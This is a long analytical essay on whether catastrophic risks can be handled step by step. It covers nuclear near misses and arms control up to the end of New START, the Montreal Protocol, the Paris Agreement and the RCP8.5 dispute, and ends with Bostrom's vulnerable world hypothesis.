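The political scientist Scott Sagan studied many such incidents in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He compared two theories about dangerous organisations. According to the optimistic one, an organisation can be extremely safe if its leaders care about safety and it trains people well, has backups for everything and learns from its mistakes. The sociologist Charles Perrow proposed the other theory, that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems that leave little time to correct errors and whose parts interact in complicated ways.

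Sagan found more support for Perrow's theory than he had expected. During the Cuban crisis, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised a sabotage alarm. At another base, in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, and pilots ran to fighters armed with nuclear weapons, thinking war had started. An officer drove onto the runway and flashed his lights to stop them.

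He also found that backups could create new dangers. In the 1960s the Air Force kept a B-52 circling over its radar base at Thule in Greenland, so that if it lost contact with the base, the crew could report whether the base had been destroyed. In January 1968 a B-52 on this mission caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. If one of them had exploded, the Air Force might have lost contact with both the base and the plane at the same time, and that would have looked like a Soviet attack.

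The US Defense Department has acknowledged 32 serious accidents with nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980, none of which caused a nuclear explosion. This counts in favour of the optimists, but 32 accidents are too few to show that the risk was tiny. Even if each had carried a 9% chance of a nuclear explosion, there would still have been about a 5% chance that none occurred. The average risk was probably much lower, since some of the weapons had no nuclear core inserted and could not have produced a nuclear explosion.

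The Air Force learned from its accidents. It stopped keeping armed bombers in the air after the crash at Thule, and in the late 1960s the government adopted a much stricter safety standard, which the National Security Archive describes as an annual risk of accidental explosion no higher than one in a million for an arsenal of 10,000 or more weapons. But in the mid-1970s Sandia's experts found that they could not say how unsafe some of the older weapons were in a crash or a fire. Because no weapon had exploded by accident, senior officials decided they could do more studies and make gradual improvements as better weapons became available. The experts found this disturbing. They were right to be disturbed, because the officials were treating the absence of a disaster as proof that their safety margin was adequate, despite near misses that suggested otherwise.

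Benoît Pelopidas, a scholar of nuclear politics, thinks this kind of mistake is general. In *The unbearable lightness of luck* (2017), he argues that overconfidence in people's ability to control nuclear weapons is itself dangerous, and that scholars and officials have failed to learn from past crises how limited that control was. He finds this overconfidence particularly acute in France. He also challenges the assumption that fear of nuclear weapons automatically makes leaders cautious. If leaders credit a lucky escape to skill, they may well take the same risk again.

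Some of the people involved credited luck. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said that at Goldsboro only "the failure of two wires to cross" had prevented an explosion, and of the Cuban crisis he said that "we lucked out". Former secretary of state Dean Acheson called the outcome of that crisis "plain dumb luck". But these witnesses also had opinions to defend. Acheson had advised Kennedy to bomb the missile sites, so he had a reason to credit luck rather than Kennedy's decision not to bomb them. McNamara said much of this after becoming a critic of nuclear weapons. Hatfield's *Luck in War* quotes a later defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, who said that the Cold War "wasn't won through fate or luck" and praised the resolve of free nations.

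How much was luck depends on how likely each near miss was to lead to nuclear war, as well as on how many there were. If there were ten serious ones, each with a 5% chance of leading to war, the world had about a 60% chance of escaping all of them. If each had a 30% chance, it had less than a 3% chance. The disputes about B-59 and Petrov are mostly about this probability. But the details seem very hard to reconcile with a comfortable margin, and in the case of B-59 the treaties and locks contributed nothing. So luck probably played a real part, though no one can say how large.

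The limited measures more plausibly achieved two narrower successes. They made accidents and unauthorised use less likely, and they probably slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. The United States also helped slow the spread by protecting allies who might otherwise have wanted their own bombs, and by putting heavy pressure on South Korea and Taiwan to stop trying to build them.

### What the extreme proposals contributed

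People who asked for much more than limited measures helped bring some of those measures about. In July 1955 Bertrand Russell, who had by then stopped calling for threats of war against the Soviet Union, published a manifesto that Albert Einstein had signed shortly before his death. It warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race and called on governments to renounce war altogether.

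Governments did not renounce war, as the Russell-Einstein manifesto had urged. But the manifesto also invited scientists from both sides to meet, and from 1957 they did so at the Pugwash conferences, named after the village in Nova Scotia that hosted the first one. There, American and Soviet scientists with connections to their governments could discuss how to detect underground tests. In the 1960s the Americans also used such meetings to persuade Soviet colleagues that missile defences would speed up the arms race. Soviet officials at first found this idea absurd, but it became the basis of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The manifesto was less absolute than its reputation, since it supported an agreement to give up nuclear weapons as a useful first step, even though this would not solve the problem.

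Mass movements worked mainly by making inaction unpopular. In the late 1950s, campaigners who wanted to abolish nuclear weapons found that fallout worried people more than the distant prospect of war. Parents in St Louis posted their children's milk teeth to scientists, who measured the strontium from fallout in them. The focus on fallout gave Kennedy public support for a test ban, but it also weakened the movement, because many people lost interest once testing moved underground.

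The effect of the 1980s protests is harder to assess. About a million people marched in New York in June 1982 to demand a freeze on nuclear weapons, and huge crowds opposed the new American missiles in Europe. In 1981 President Ronald Reagan had offered to cancel those missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped its own, partly to calm European opinion. Some of his advisers liked the offer because they expected Moscow to refuse. Six years later Gorbachev accepted a version of it in the INF Treaty. The historian Lawrence Wittner gives the protests much of the credit, while Reagan's admirers credit his military build-up and his refusal to back down. Gorbachev's wish to end the arms race was probably more important than either.

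Reagan wanted to abolish nuclear weapons. At Reykjavik in October 1986, he and Gorbachev came close to agreeing to eliminate them, but could not agree on Reagan's plan for missile defences in space. The talks still showed each government how much the other was willing to give up, and the INF Treaty followed fourteen months later. An extreme proposal can therefore help people reach a smaller agreement. The Baruch Plan also had some of this effect, since the IAEA grew out of the same idea, but governments took eleven years to create even that weaker version.

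### The end of New START

Most of the limits on American and Russian weapons have ended. The United States left the treaty on missile defences in 2002 and left the INF Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking it. New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without any agreed limit for the first time in more than half a century (Croucher, 2026, *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*).

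President Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to New START's main limits while the two countries negotiated a new agreement. President Donald Trump declined, and his secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called for a "new era" of arms control that would include China. The Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) summed up the first six months without limits in a headline that translates as "How the American 'best' became the enemy of the good". In September the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026). Russia's complaint is less convincing because it suspended its own participation in the treaty, including inspections, in 2023.

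The American position also has some merit. China has about 620 warheads, and the US Defense Department expected it to have around 1,000 by 2030, so an agreement that leaves China out may not last. But by holding out for a wider agreement, the United States gave up a limit that was available, and no wider agreement has been reached.

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", a sentence Reagan and Gorbachev agreed on in 1985. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), set no timetable and announced no arms control talks. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) points out that the three countries already belong to a similar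 dialogue with Britain and France, and that it has produced no tangible results since 2010. It recommends that all five countries freeze the size of their forces, and that the United States and Russia negotiate a successor to New START.

The total number of warheads is still falling, but only because the United States and Russia are dismantling weapons they retired years ago. The number available for use rose by 141 in a year to 9,745, according to L'Orient Today's *monitor sees concerning rise in deployed nuclear weapons*. SIPRI, a Swedish institute that tracks arsenals, thinks new warheads will probably soon outnumber dismantled ones. Governments are also telling each other less. Britain stopped publishing figures for its stockpile in 2021, and France announced in early 2026 that it would do the same.

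Cold War methods of handling a crisis may no longer work. Wheeler and Williams argue in *Surviving the Unmanageable* that these methods have become fragile, because there are now more nuclear powers and crises can spread through more kinds of technology. This is more worrying because the methods may never have been as sound as they looked.

Popper and Lindblom favored small steps because people can reverse them if they turn out badly. But the end of New START shows that governments can also reverse measures that work, and that a treaty with an expiry date ends unless they replace it.

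### Did the world miss its chance?

The weapons have outlasted most of the treaties. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the European Journal of International Relations, traces this to the failure of "macrosecuritisation" in 1945 and 1946. The term means persuading people that something threatens all of humanity and justifies extraordinary measures. Many scientists and some politicians saw the bomb this way, but Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered giving it up. By the time most people recognised the danger, armed forces, alliances and ideas about security had grown up around the weapons and made them very hard to remove, which is an example of Collingridge's dilemma.

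The article gives another reason why governments keep nuclear weapons. If the weapons make major wars rarer but far worse, each generation gets most of the benefit and leaves much of the risk to later ones. Each government can reasonably expect deterrence to hold during its own term, so none has a strong reason to give it up. The conclusion that deterrence must eventually fail depends on the yearly risk not falling fast enough, but governments have an incentive to pass the problem on either way.

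Using surveys of the public, Howard Schuman and his colleagues similarly found in the 1980s that many Americans thought a nuclear war was quite likely to kill them, but few named it as one of the country's most important problems. They thought it was a matter for the distant future or that they could do nothing about it. Most people, then, seem to have responded to a frightening long-range projection by neglecting it, not by demanding world government.

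The lock-in argument is a serious challenge to anyone who distrusts long-range projections. In 1946 the United States had nine bombs, which could not have destroyed humanity. The only reason to accept a measure as drastic as international control of every uranium mine was a forecast of what the arsenals would become. That forecast was right, and by the time the danger was visible to the people who had waited for evidence of it, it could no longer be removed easily.

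But the chance was probably never real. If the Western public had fully accepted the forecast, the United States might have made a more generous offer, but Stalin would also have had to accept it, and he was already building his own bomb.

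## The ozone layer and climate change

The depletion of the ozone layer is the strongest example of a danger that governments handled step by step. They began with a weak treaty in 1987 and tightened it until they had ended nearly all production of the chemicals responsible. Governments have used a somewhat similar method for climate change since 2015. The outlook has improved, but they have moved too slowly to prevent some lasting losses.

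### Acting before the harm was clear

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators and spray cans because these gases don't burn, poison people or react with much. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland pointed out that nothing in the lower atmosphere destroys CFCs, so they drift up into the stratosphere. There, ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A single chlorine atom can destroy about 100,000 molecules of ozone, which absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. CFCs stay in the air for fifty to a hundred years, so the damage would continue long after people stopped making them.

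Nobody had yet observed any loss of ozone, and the projections kept changing. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that continued emissions would eventually destroy about 7% of the ozone layer. It raised the estimate to about 16% in 1979, then lowered it to between 2% and 4% in 1984. The United States and a few other countries banned most CFC spray cans in the late 1970s, when substitutes were already cheap. They did not restrict CFCs in refrigerators and foam, and DuPont, the largest producer, stopped most of its work on substitutes around 1980, when further rules looked unlikely.

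In May 1985 three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that spring ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen by about a third since the 1960s. No model had predicted this ozone hole, because the models left out reactions on ice clouds high above Antarctica. The long-range projections had underestimated the danger.

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had confirmed that CFCs caused the ozone hole. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the delegates had set the hole aside because nobody could yet explain it. The hole had frightened the public, which probably helped the treaty, but the formal case rested on projections, some of them extremely long-range. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that ozone loss would otherwise cause more than 5 million American deaths from skin cancer by 2165.

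Governments took small steps to protect the ozone layer, but they took the first ones because of a forecast about the next century, which weakens the use of ozone as an argument against long-range projections. If they had waited until doctors could count the extra cancers, the CFCs in the air by then would have gone on destroying ozone for decades.

### How a weak treaty became a strong one

The 1987 treaty required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s and gave poorer countries ten more years. These cuts were too small to stop chlorine from rising in the stratosphere, even if every country had complied, because CFCs last so long.

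But the negotiators had made the treaty easy to change. Governments agreed to review the science at least every four years, and could then tighten the limits on any chemical already in the treaty. If they could not reach consensus, a two-thirds majority could decide. The new limits would bind every member without being ratified again, though adding a new chemical still required an amendment, which each country had to ratify. In 1990 governments agreed to end CFC production in rich countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date forward to 1996. Poorer countries followed in 2010.

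The Montreal Protocol used trade rules to discourage countries from staying out. Members had to stop buying CFCs from non-members, and later stopped selling to them too, so a country that refused to join risked losing both suppliers and customers. Von Neumann thought bans on technology would fail because cheaters would gain an advantage, but the protocol shows that governments can sometimes arrange trade so that staying out is a disadvantage.

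Poorer countries also objected, fairly, that rich countries had caused most of the problem. In 1990 governments set up a fund to pay these countries' extra costs of switching to other chemicals, and it has since provided more than $4 billion. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992, and every country now belongs.

The phase-out of CFCs led many companies to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, which do not harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments corrected this through the same process in 2016, when they agreed in Kigali to phase down hydrofluorocarbons too.

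The last full international assessment, in 2022, projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. NOAA (2026), the US agency that monitors the atmosphere, still expects recovery later this century. The size of the hole varies greatly with the weather. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, while NOAA ranks the 2026 hole as the seventh largest in 48 years. An unusually strong ring of winds around Antarctica enlarged the 2026 hole, which might have been 3.5 million square kilometres larger with the chlorine levels of 2000.

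How much damage the treaty prevented is less certain. In 2009 Paul Newman and colleagues simulated a world without controls, in which two-thirds of the ozone layer was gone by 2065. They assumed that CFC production would keep growing by 3% a year. Population forecasters were misled by the same kind of assumption, that people would not change their behaviour. People would surely have acted before 2065, but there would already have been far more chlorine in the atmosphere, and they could not have removed it.

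Ozone depletion was also an unusually easy problem to solve. A few dozen companies made nearly all the CFCs, and the largest could expect to sell the replacements. The American government thought the treaty would be worth the cost to the United States even if few other countries complied. Scientists could check compliance by measuring CFCs in the atmosphere. In 2018 they noticed that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, traced much of the increase to eastern China, and saw emissions fall again after the Chinese authorities cracked down. Such corrections may become harder if the monitoring network is shrinking, as the World Meteorological Organization has warned, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026).

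### How the Paris Agreement works

Governments first tried to deal with climate change by copying part of the ozone model. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits on rich countries' emissions, but the United States never ratified it, Canada withdrew, and China had no limit. Governments mostly failed to agree on a successor in Copenhagen in 2009.

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country sets its own target in a pledge it submits every five years, and each pledge is supposed to be more ambitious than the last. Countries report their progress under common rules. Every five years they also review their collective progress toward the shared goal of holding warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and trying to limit it to 1.5°C. The pledges can tighten over time, like the limits on CFCs, but a majority of countries cannot tighten another country's pledge. The agreement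 has no penalty for missing a pledge and no trade restrictions to deter countries from leaving. The United States has left twice, most recently in January 2026.

Projected warming has fallen considerably since before the Paris Agreement, but it is still far above the goal. Before Paris, the International Energy Agency projected 3.5°C of warming by 2100, and the research group Climate Action Tracker projected 3.6°C. Climate Action Tracker has since lowered its figure to 2.6°C, according to Hausfather, Peters and Forster's *On the death of RCP8.5*. The UN Environment Programme projected in October 2026 that warming would reach 2.8°C under current policies, or 2.6°C if countries carry out their pledges, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026).

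A year earlier UNEP had put the figure for the pledges at 2.3 to 2.5°C. Small changes like this call for caution, since they can come partly from changes in method. PBL's *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025) attributes 0.1°C of the previous year's improvement to such changes. The size of the remaining gap is clearer. According to UNEP's summary, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), the newest pledges would cut emissions by 11 to 15% between 2025 and 2035. Returning to 1.5°C by 2100 with as little overshoot as possible would require a 45% cut.

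Countries set their own targets, so meeting them may mean very little. The climate scientist Joeri Rogelj points out that the countries on track to meet their pledges have typically chosen "unambitious" targets, much weaker than what their current trends would achieve anyway (Rogelj, 2026). Many other countries need stronger policies just to meet their pledges.

Nobody knows how much of the improvement is due to the Paris Agreement. UNEP called its role "pivotal" in 2025, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP*. Hausfather and colleagues are more cautious, because clean energy would probably have kept getting cheaper without it.

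### Cheap solar power and batteries

Solar power has grown faster than nearly every forecast predicted. In 2009, the International Energy Agency expected the world to have 244 gigawatts of solar capacity by 2030. The world passed that figure around 2016.

The price of solar panels has fallen by roughly 20% each time the total number ever made has doubled. Ten doublings, about a thousandfold increase, would therefore reduce the price to about 11% of its starting level (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). Small repeated gains can compound just as small yearly risks do. Battery pack prices have fallen similarly, from over $1,000 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to about $108 in 2025. Cheaper batteries let people use midday solar power in the evening, and they made electric cars affordable enough to account for about a quarter of new car sales in 2025.

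Julian Simon would have expected solar prices to fall, but they did not fall on their own. Hausfather and colleagues trace the history through research at Bell Labs in the 1950s and the US Department of Energy in the 1970s, then subsidies in Japan and Germany, and finally enormous investment in China. No one planned the whole sequence. Each government took a limited step, often for reasons that had little to do with the climate, and later governments built on the results. This history is probably the best evidence in the climate record for handling a danger step by step. Some of the German subsidies were also a response to long-range warming projections, so in this case a frightening forecast helped produce a moderate policy that worked.

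Cheap clean energy has also made it harder to return to heavy coal use. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, argues that even if governments repealed their climate policies, coal use would not grow as much as older scenarios assumed. In the new "high" scenario, which assumes such a rollback, warming reaches 3.3°C in 2100.

So far, though, the world has mostly added clean energy on top of fossil fuels. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose again in 2025. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their yearly greenhouse gas emissions by a combined 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 others increased theirs by 7.2 billion. Emissions growth has slowed, from 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8% a year since.

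### The dispute over RCP8.5

For more than a decade, many of the most alarming climate projections came from a scenario called RCP8.5. Modellers published it in 2011 and named it after the extra heating it would produce by 2100, 8.5 watts per square metre of the earth's surface. In this scenario, carbon dioxide emissions triple over the century and coal use rises fivefold, leading to nearly 5°C of warming.

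The scenario's designers wanted a case near the top of the plausible range, at about the 90th percentile of scenarios without climate policy. But many researchers and journalists presented it as "business as usual", meaning what would happen if nobody did anything. Hausfather and colleagues partly blame poor communication between the people who build energy scenarios and the climate scientists who use them. The mistake was also easier to make because coal use had been growing very fast when the scenario came out.

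In *Emissions*, a commentary in the journal Nature, Hausfather and Peters (2020) asked researchers to stop treating the worst case as the most likely outcome. They argued that it had become less plausible each year as clean energy got cheaper and coal use levelled off. Michael Mann (2020) criticised the commentary the same day in *The STORY about the ‘business as usual’ story is misleading*. He contrasted its figure of about 3°C of warming with the range of 3 to 5°C that people usually took from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science.

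That August, Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy of the Woods Hole Research Center defended RCP8.5 more fully. They showed that total global carbon dioxide emissions from 2005 to 2020 had matched the scenario to within about 1%. They also argued that current policies were consistent with it until mid-century, so it was still useful for planning over the next few decades.

Hausfather and Peters replied that the match depended on uncertain estimates of emissions from deforestation and other land use, while fossil fuel emissions were already falling below the scenario's. Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020) continued to defend RCP8.5, calling it "neither problematic nor misleading" in the title of their *Reply to Hausfather and Peters*.

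Hausfather and Peters had the better argument about 2100. Fifteen years of agreement is weak evidence about the following eighty, because scenarios that end far apart can start close together, as population projections do. Schwalm and his colleagues had a reasonable point about shorter periods. Planners need a bad case to prepare for, but it shouldn't be labelled the expected one.

Scenario builders have now dropped the old high-emissions scenario. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, set out the scenarios for the next IPCC report and judged the old high emissions "implausible". An earlier study, *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble*, had put the chance of exceeding those emissions in 2100 at well below 1%. Warming in 2100 ranges from 1.6 to 3.3°C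 in the new scenarios, compared with 1.5 to 4.7°C in the previous set.

President Donald Trump announced that the UN's climate committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" Climate scientists replied on the blog RealClimate (2026) that researchers replace their scenarios for every round of reports and had planned this change for years. That is true, but it understates the change, because the top of the range has come down for the first time in four generations of models. On Hausfather's estimate, real progress accounts for about 0.7°C of the 1.7°C gap between the old high scenario and the current path, and the remaining 1°C was never likely to happen.

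The new scenarios are still worrying. If policies stay as they are, the central estimate is 2.9°C of warming in 2100, with a one in four chance of more than 4°C by 2150. The climate may also be more sensitive than the central estimate assumes, and removing the highest emissions from the scenarios doesn't make that less likely.

### Collapse and denial

The most extreme climate forecasts have gone far beyond RCP8.5. In November 2016 Guy McPherson, a retired ecologist from the University of Arizona, told a New Zealand television programme that he could not imagine any humans being left in ten years. Those ten years have just passed. Jem Bendell, a professor of sustainability in England, argued in his 2018 paper "Deep Adaptation" that societal collapse was inevitable in the near term. A journal had asked for major revisions, so he published the paper himself, and it reached a very large audience.

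Others demanded drastic action. Extinction Rebellion, a British protest movement founded in 2018, wanted Britain to reach net zero emissions by 2025, meaning that it would emit no more greenhouse gas than it removed from the atmosphere. Britain had taken nearly thirty years to cut its emissions by a little over 40%.

These examples are weaker evidence than they seem that long-range projections cause extreme positions. The standard models' projections to 2100 are fairly moderate. McPherson and Bendell were more alarming because they expected disaster much sooner, within years or a couple of decades.

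At the other extreme, Senator James Inhofe of Oklahoma called man-made global warming a hoax and brought a snowball into the Senate in February 2015 to support his claim. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that climate change was the "greatest con job ever perpetrated on the world".

Demands for drastic action may encourage some of this denial. In 2014 the psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay told Americans about a possible solution to global warming, then asked whether they accepted a scientific statement about future warming. Among Republicans, 22% agreed with the statement when the solution was government regulation, compared with 55% when it relied on the free market. People may therefore reject a projection because they dislike the policy it seems to call for. This was one experiment about stated opinions, and it cannot explain denial by politicians who had other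 reasons to oppose limits on fossil fuels.

Missed goals could lead to resignation too. UNEP announced in September 2026 that the world would overshoot 1.5°C. In *UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'* (2026), the research group Climate Analytics complained that the report said too little about phasing out fossil fuels and warned that readers might give up. Treating a target as a cliff edge is dangerous, since 1.8°C of warming is still much better than 2.8°C.

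### What delay costs

Handling a danger step by step works best when people can correct their errors, which is difficult with carbon dioxide. Much of it stays in the air for centuries, so warming depends mainly on the total amount people have emitted. The world keeps warming as long as people emit more than they remove.

UNEP estimates that every five years of emissions at the current rate adds about 200 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and raises peak warming by about 0.1°C. Suppose people emit 40 billion tonnes a year and start cutting now, by the same amount each year, to reach zero in 30 years. They would emit 40 × 30 / 2 = 600 billion tonnes on the way, which would add about 0.3°C. The table shows how fast they would have to cut if they started later and still kept the added warming to 0.3°C.

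| Years of delay | Emitted during the delay (billion tonnes) | Years left to reach zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30 |
| 5 | 200 | 20 |
| 10 | 400 | 10 |
| 15 | 600 | 0 |

Each year of delay shortens the time available for cutting emissions by two years, because emissions average half the full rate during a steady cut to zero. After fifteen years of delay, people would have to stop all emissions overnight. If they put off a moderate policy for long enough, they have to either adopt an extreme one or accept more warming. This reverses part of the argument against long-range projections, since here ignoring the projection eventually leaves only drastic options.

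One advantage of waiting was lower prices. A country that bought its solar panels in 2025 paid a small fraction of what Germany had paid twenty years earlier. But prices fell because Germany and others bought early, so no country would have gained this advantage if all of them had waited.

Later generations could also try to make up for the delay by taking carbon dioxide out of the air. UNEP's path back to 1.5°C needs about 320 billion tonnes of removal this century. Doing all of it between 2050 and 2100 would mean removing 6.4 billion tonnes a year, about a sixth of what people now emit. Nearly all removal today comes from growing forests rather than machines. Planning on expanding removal that much means relying on a very optimistic long-range projection.

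### What people have already lost

The first clear loss is the chance to keep warming at or very near 1.5°C. UNEP now considers a larger overshoot "imminent and unavoidable". The lowest path it still thinks possible has a 66% chance of keeping peak warming to between 1.7 and 1.8°C, and about an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. That path would require emissions to start falling steeply at once, which they have not done.

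Returning to 1.5°C after an overshoot would not bring back extinct species, and seas would keep rising for centuries. According to Health Policy Watch, UNEP's overshoot report warns that "the collapse of habitability has already begun" for some low-lying island states. Salt is getting into their fresh water, and floods reach further inland.

Some losses may come from tipping points, thresholds beyond which a change keeps itself going even if warming stops. In October 2025 a group of 160 scientists led by the University of Exeter judged that warm-water coral reefs had passed their tipping point, which the group put at about 1.2°C of warming. Bleaching had affected more than 80% of the world's reefs since 2023. Peter Mumby, a reef scientist at the University of Queensland, accepted that reefs were declining but thought some could adapt and survive even at 2°C. Most reefs are in serious trouble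 on either view, though assuming that all of them will be lost would be a mistake.

West Antarctica may be another case. In 2023 Kaitlin Naughten and colleagues simulated the sea that melts its floating ice shelves from below, and found that it would warm about three times as fast this century as last, even if the world met the 1.5°C goal. In their simulations, cutting emissions made little difference until after 2050. Losing the ice sheet would raise sea level by several metres, probably over centuries, and by the time people could see loss on that scale, they would have no practical way to stop it.

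## Dangers that may allow no second attempt

If the West Antarctic ice sheet melted, people could not restore it, but they would survive and could move their cities and better protect Greenland's ice sheet. People can learn by trial and error even after terrible losses, as long as someone survives to apply the lesson. Some dangers might leave no survivors, and others might grow too fast or spread to too many people for anyone to correct mistakes in time.

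### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are harmful or mixed. A black ball is an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than care.

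Bostrom illustrates the idea with a thought experiment called "easy nukes". The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A nuclear bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. The thought experiment supposes that a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without explaining why, and explaining would have spread the secret. If the government had closed every physics department, the students would have wondered what it was hiding, and some would have worked it out. After bombs had ruined a few cities, governments would have tried to confiscate glass and batteries, but they could never have found them all. In Bostrom's optimistic version, people abandon the cities, give up electricity and live under constant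 surveillance. In the pessimistic one, society falls apart until nobody can build a bomb any more.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless they leave what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition", which is roughly the present state of the world. The police cannot reliably stop every individual or small group, and no authority can make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

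Bostrom counts an event as devastation if it kills at least 15% of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or more than halves the world's economic output for over a decade. Billions of people could survive such an event and learn from it, so the hypothesis is broader than the claim that some mistakes are final. In the case of easy nukes, though, learning might not help much, because the instructions for making the weapons would still exist.

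He distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability:

| Bostrom's label | What goes wrong | His example |
|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery |
| Type-2a | Powerful states have strong reasons to use a devastating weapon | A nuclear first strike that the victim could not answer |
| Type-2b | Very many people each gain from doing a little harm | A climate so sensitive that emissions cause 15 or 20°C of warming |
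| Type-0 | People go ahead with a technology without noticing its danger | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet |

Trial and error would fail most clearly against hidden dangers. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Calculations indicated that it would not, and the first test, in 1945, confirmed this. In 1954 American scientists calculated that a new hydrogen bomb would yield about 6 megatons, and at most 8. It yielded 15, because one form of lithium contributed to the reaction when they had assumed it would not. The fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The scientists could correct their error before the next test, which would have been impossible after a similar error about the atmosphere.

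To show that a danger is of this kind, someone would have to identify how a single failure could reach everyone, and show that people could not safely learn about the danger on a smaller scale first. This evidence will often be theoretical, and the 1954 test showed that competent people can get such calculations badly wrong.

### An extreme remedy

Bostrom considers four ways to prevent devastation. Stopping all technological development is unrealistic, and he thinks it would itself be a catastrophe. Changing people's motives would do little against a weapon that anyone could make. Suppose one person could use it to kill anywhere from a million people to everyone alive, with each tenfold range about equally likely. Halving the number of would-be attackers would then prevent devastation in only a narrow range of cases, and Bostrom suggests it might reduce the risk by 5% or 10%.

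He concludes that only much stronger policing and global government could protect civilisation in general. To illustrate the policing, he imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. Software would interpret the recordings and send anything suspicious to an officer, who could dispatch the police or a drone. He estimates that this would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. The global authority would need the power to stop any state from using a devastating technology and to make every state watch its own citizens closely enough. Under the hypothesis, a single dominant superpower could fill this role.

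Bostrom reaches this extreme position from a long-range projection with no date. He also argues for preparing early, because a surveillance system would take many years to build, but someone might publish a recipe for mass destruction only hours or days before others used it. EA Forum's *Vulnerable world hypothesis* cites Bertrand Russell's 1945 speech to the House of Lords as an early version of the idea. Russell also concluded that only a world government with overwhelming power could keep people safe.

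Bostrom is much more cautious than Russell was. He regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He does not say whether surveillance or world government would be desirable overall, and he warns that even an unused surveillance system would create a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism". Like von Neumann, he combines a frightening projection with fairly moderate advice. For now, he suggests starting with limited measures, such as background checks in some biological laboratories and better tracking of dangerous materials.

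The remedy's main problem is that it may not allow a second attempt either. Bostrom acknowledges that if the wrong people captured a world government, they might never let anyone try an alternative. Deciding whether the risk is worth taking would require comparing the probability of permanent tyranny with that of a black ball, and nobody has a good estimate of either.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that totalitarian rule could also increase the number of people who want to destroy civilisation. His main illustration is a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade the earth after the Cultural Revolution destroys her faith in humanity. The worry is plausible, but a fictional example isn't evidence for it. Ćirković would prefer to map possible technologies in advance and find the dangerous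 ones before anyone develops them. That would be less oppressive than constant surveillance, but it would require even more long-range forecasting.

### Is the world vulnerable?

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) sets out a rival "friendly world hypothesis", that people are extremely unlikely to gain abilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if governments stay as weak as they are. Nielsen used to take this for granted but now doubts it. Nobody can test either hypothesis in the usual way, because both concern all the technologies that people might ever develop.

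Nielsen describes a hypothetical planet to show how a world could be vulnerable without anyone suspecting it. Its atmosphere is carbon dioxide, and its sand is made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Ordinary fires could not burn there, so its inhabitants might never have seen one. But magnesium can burn in carbon dioxide. Once the inhabitants understood enough chemistry to make some oxygen and an intense spark, they could start a fire that spread across the planet. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry, but the example doesn't depend on the details.

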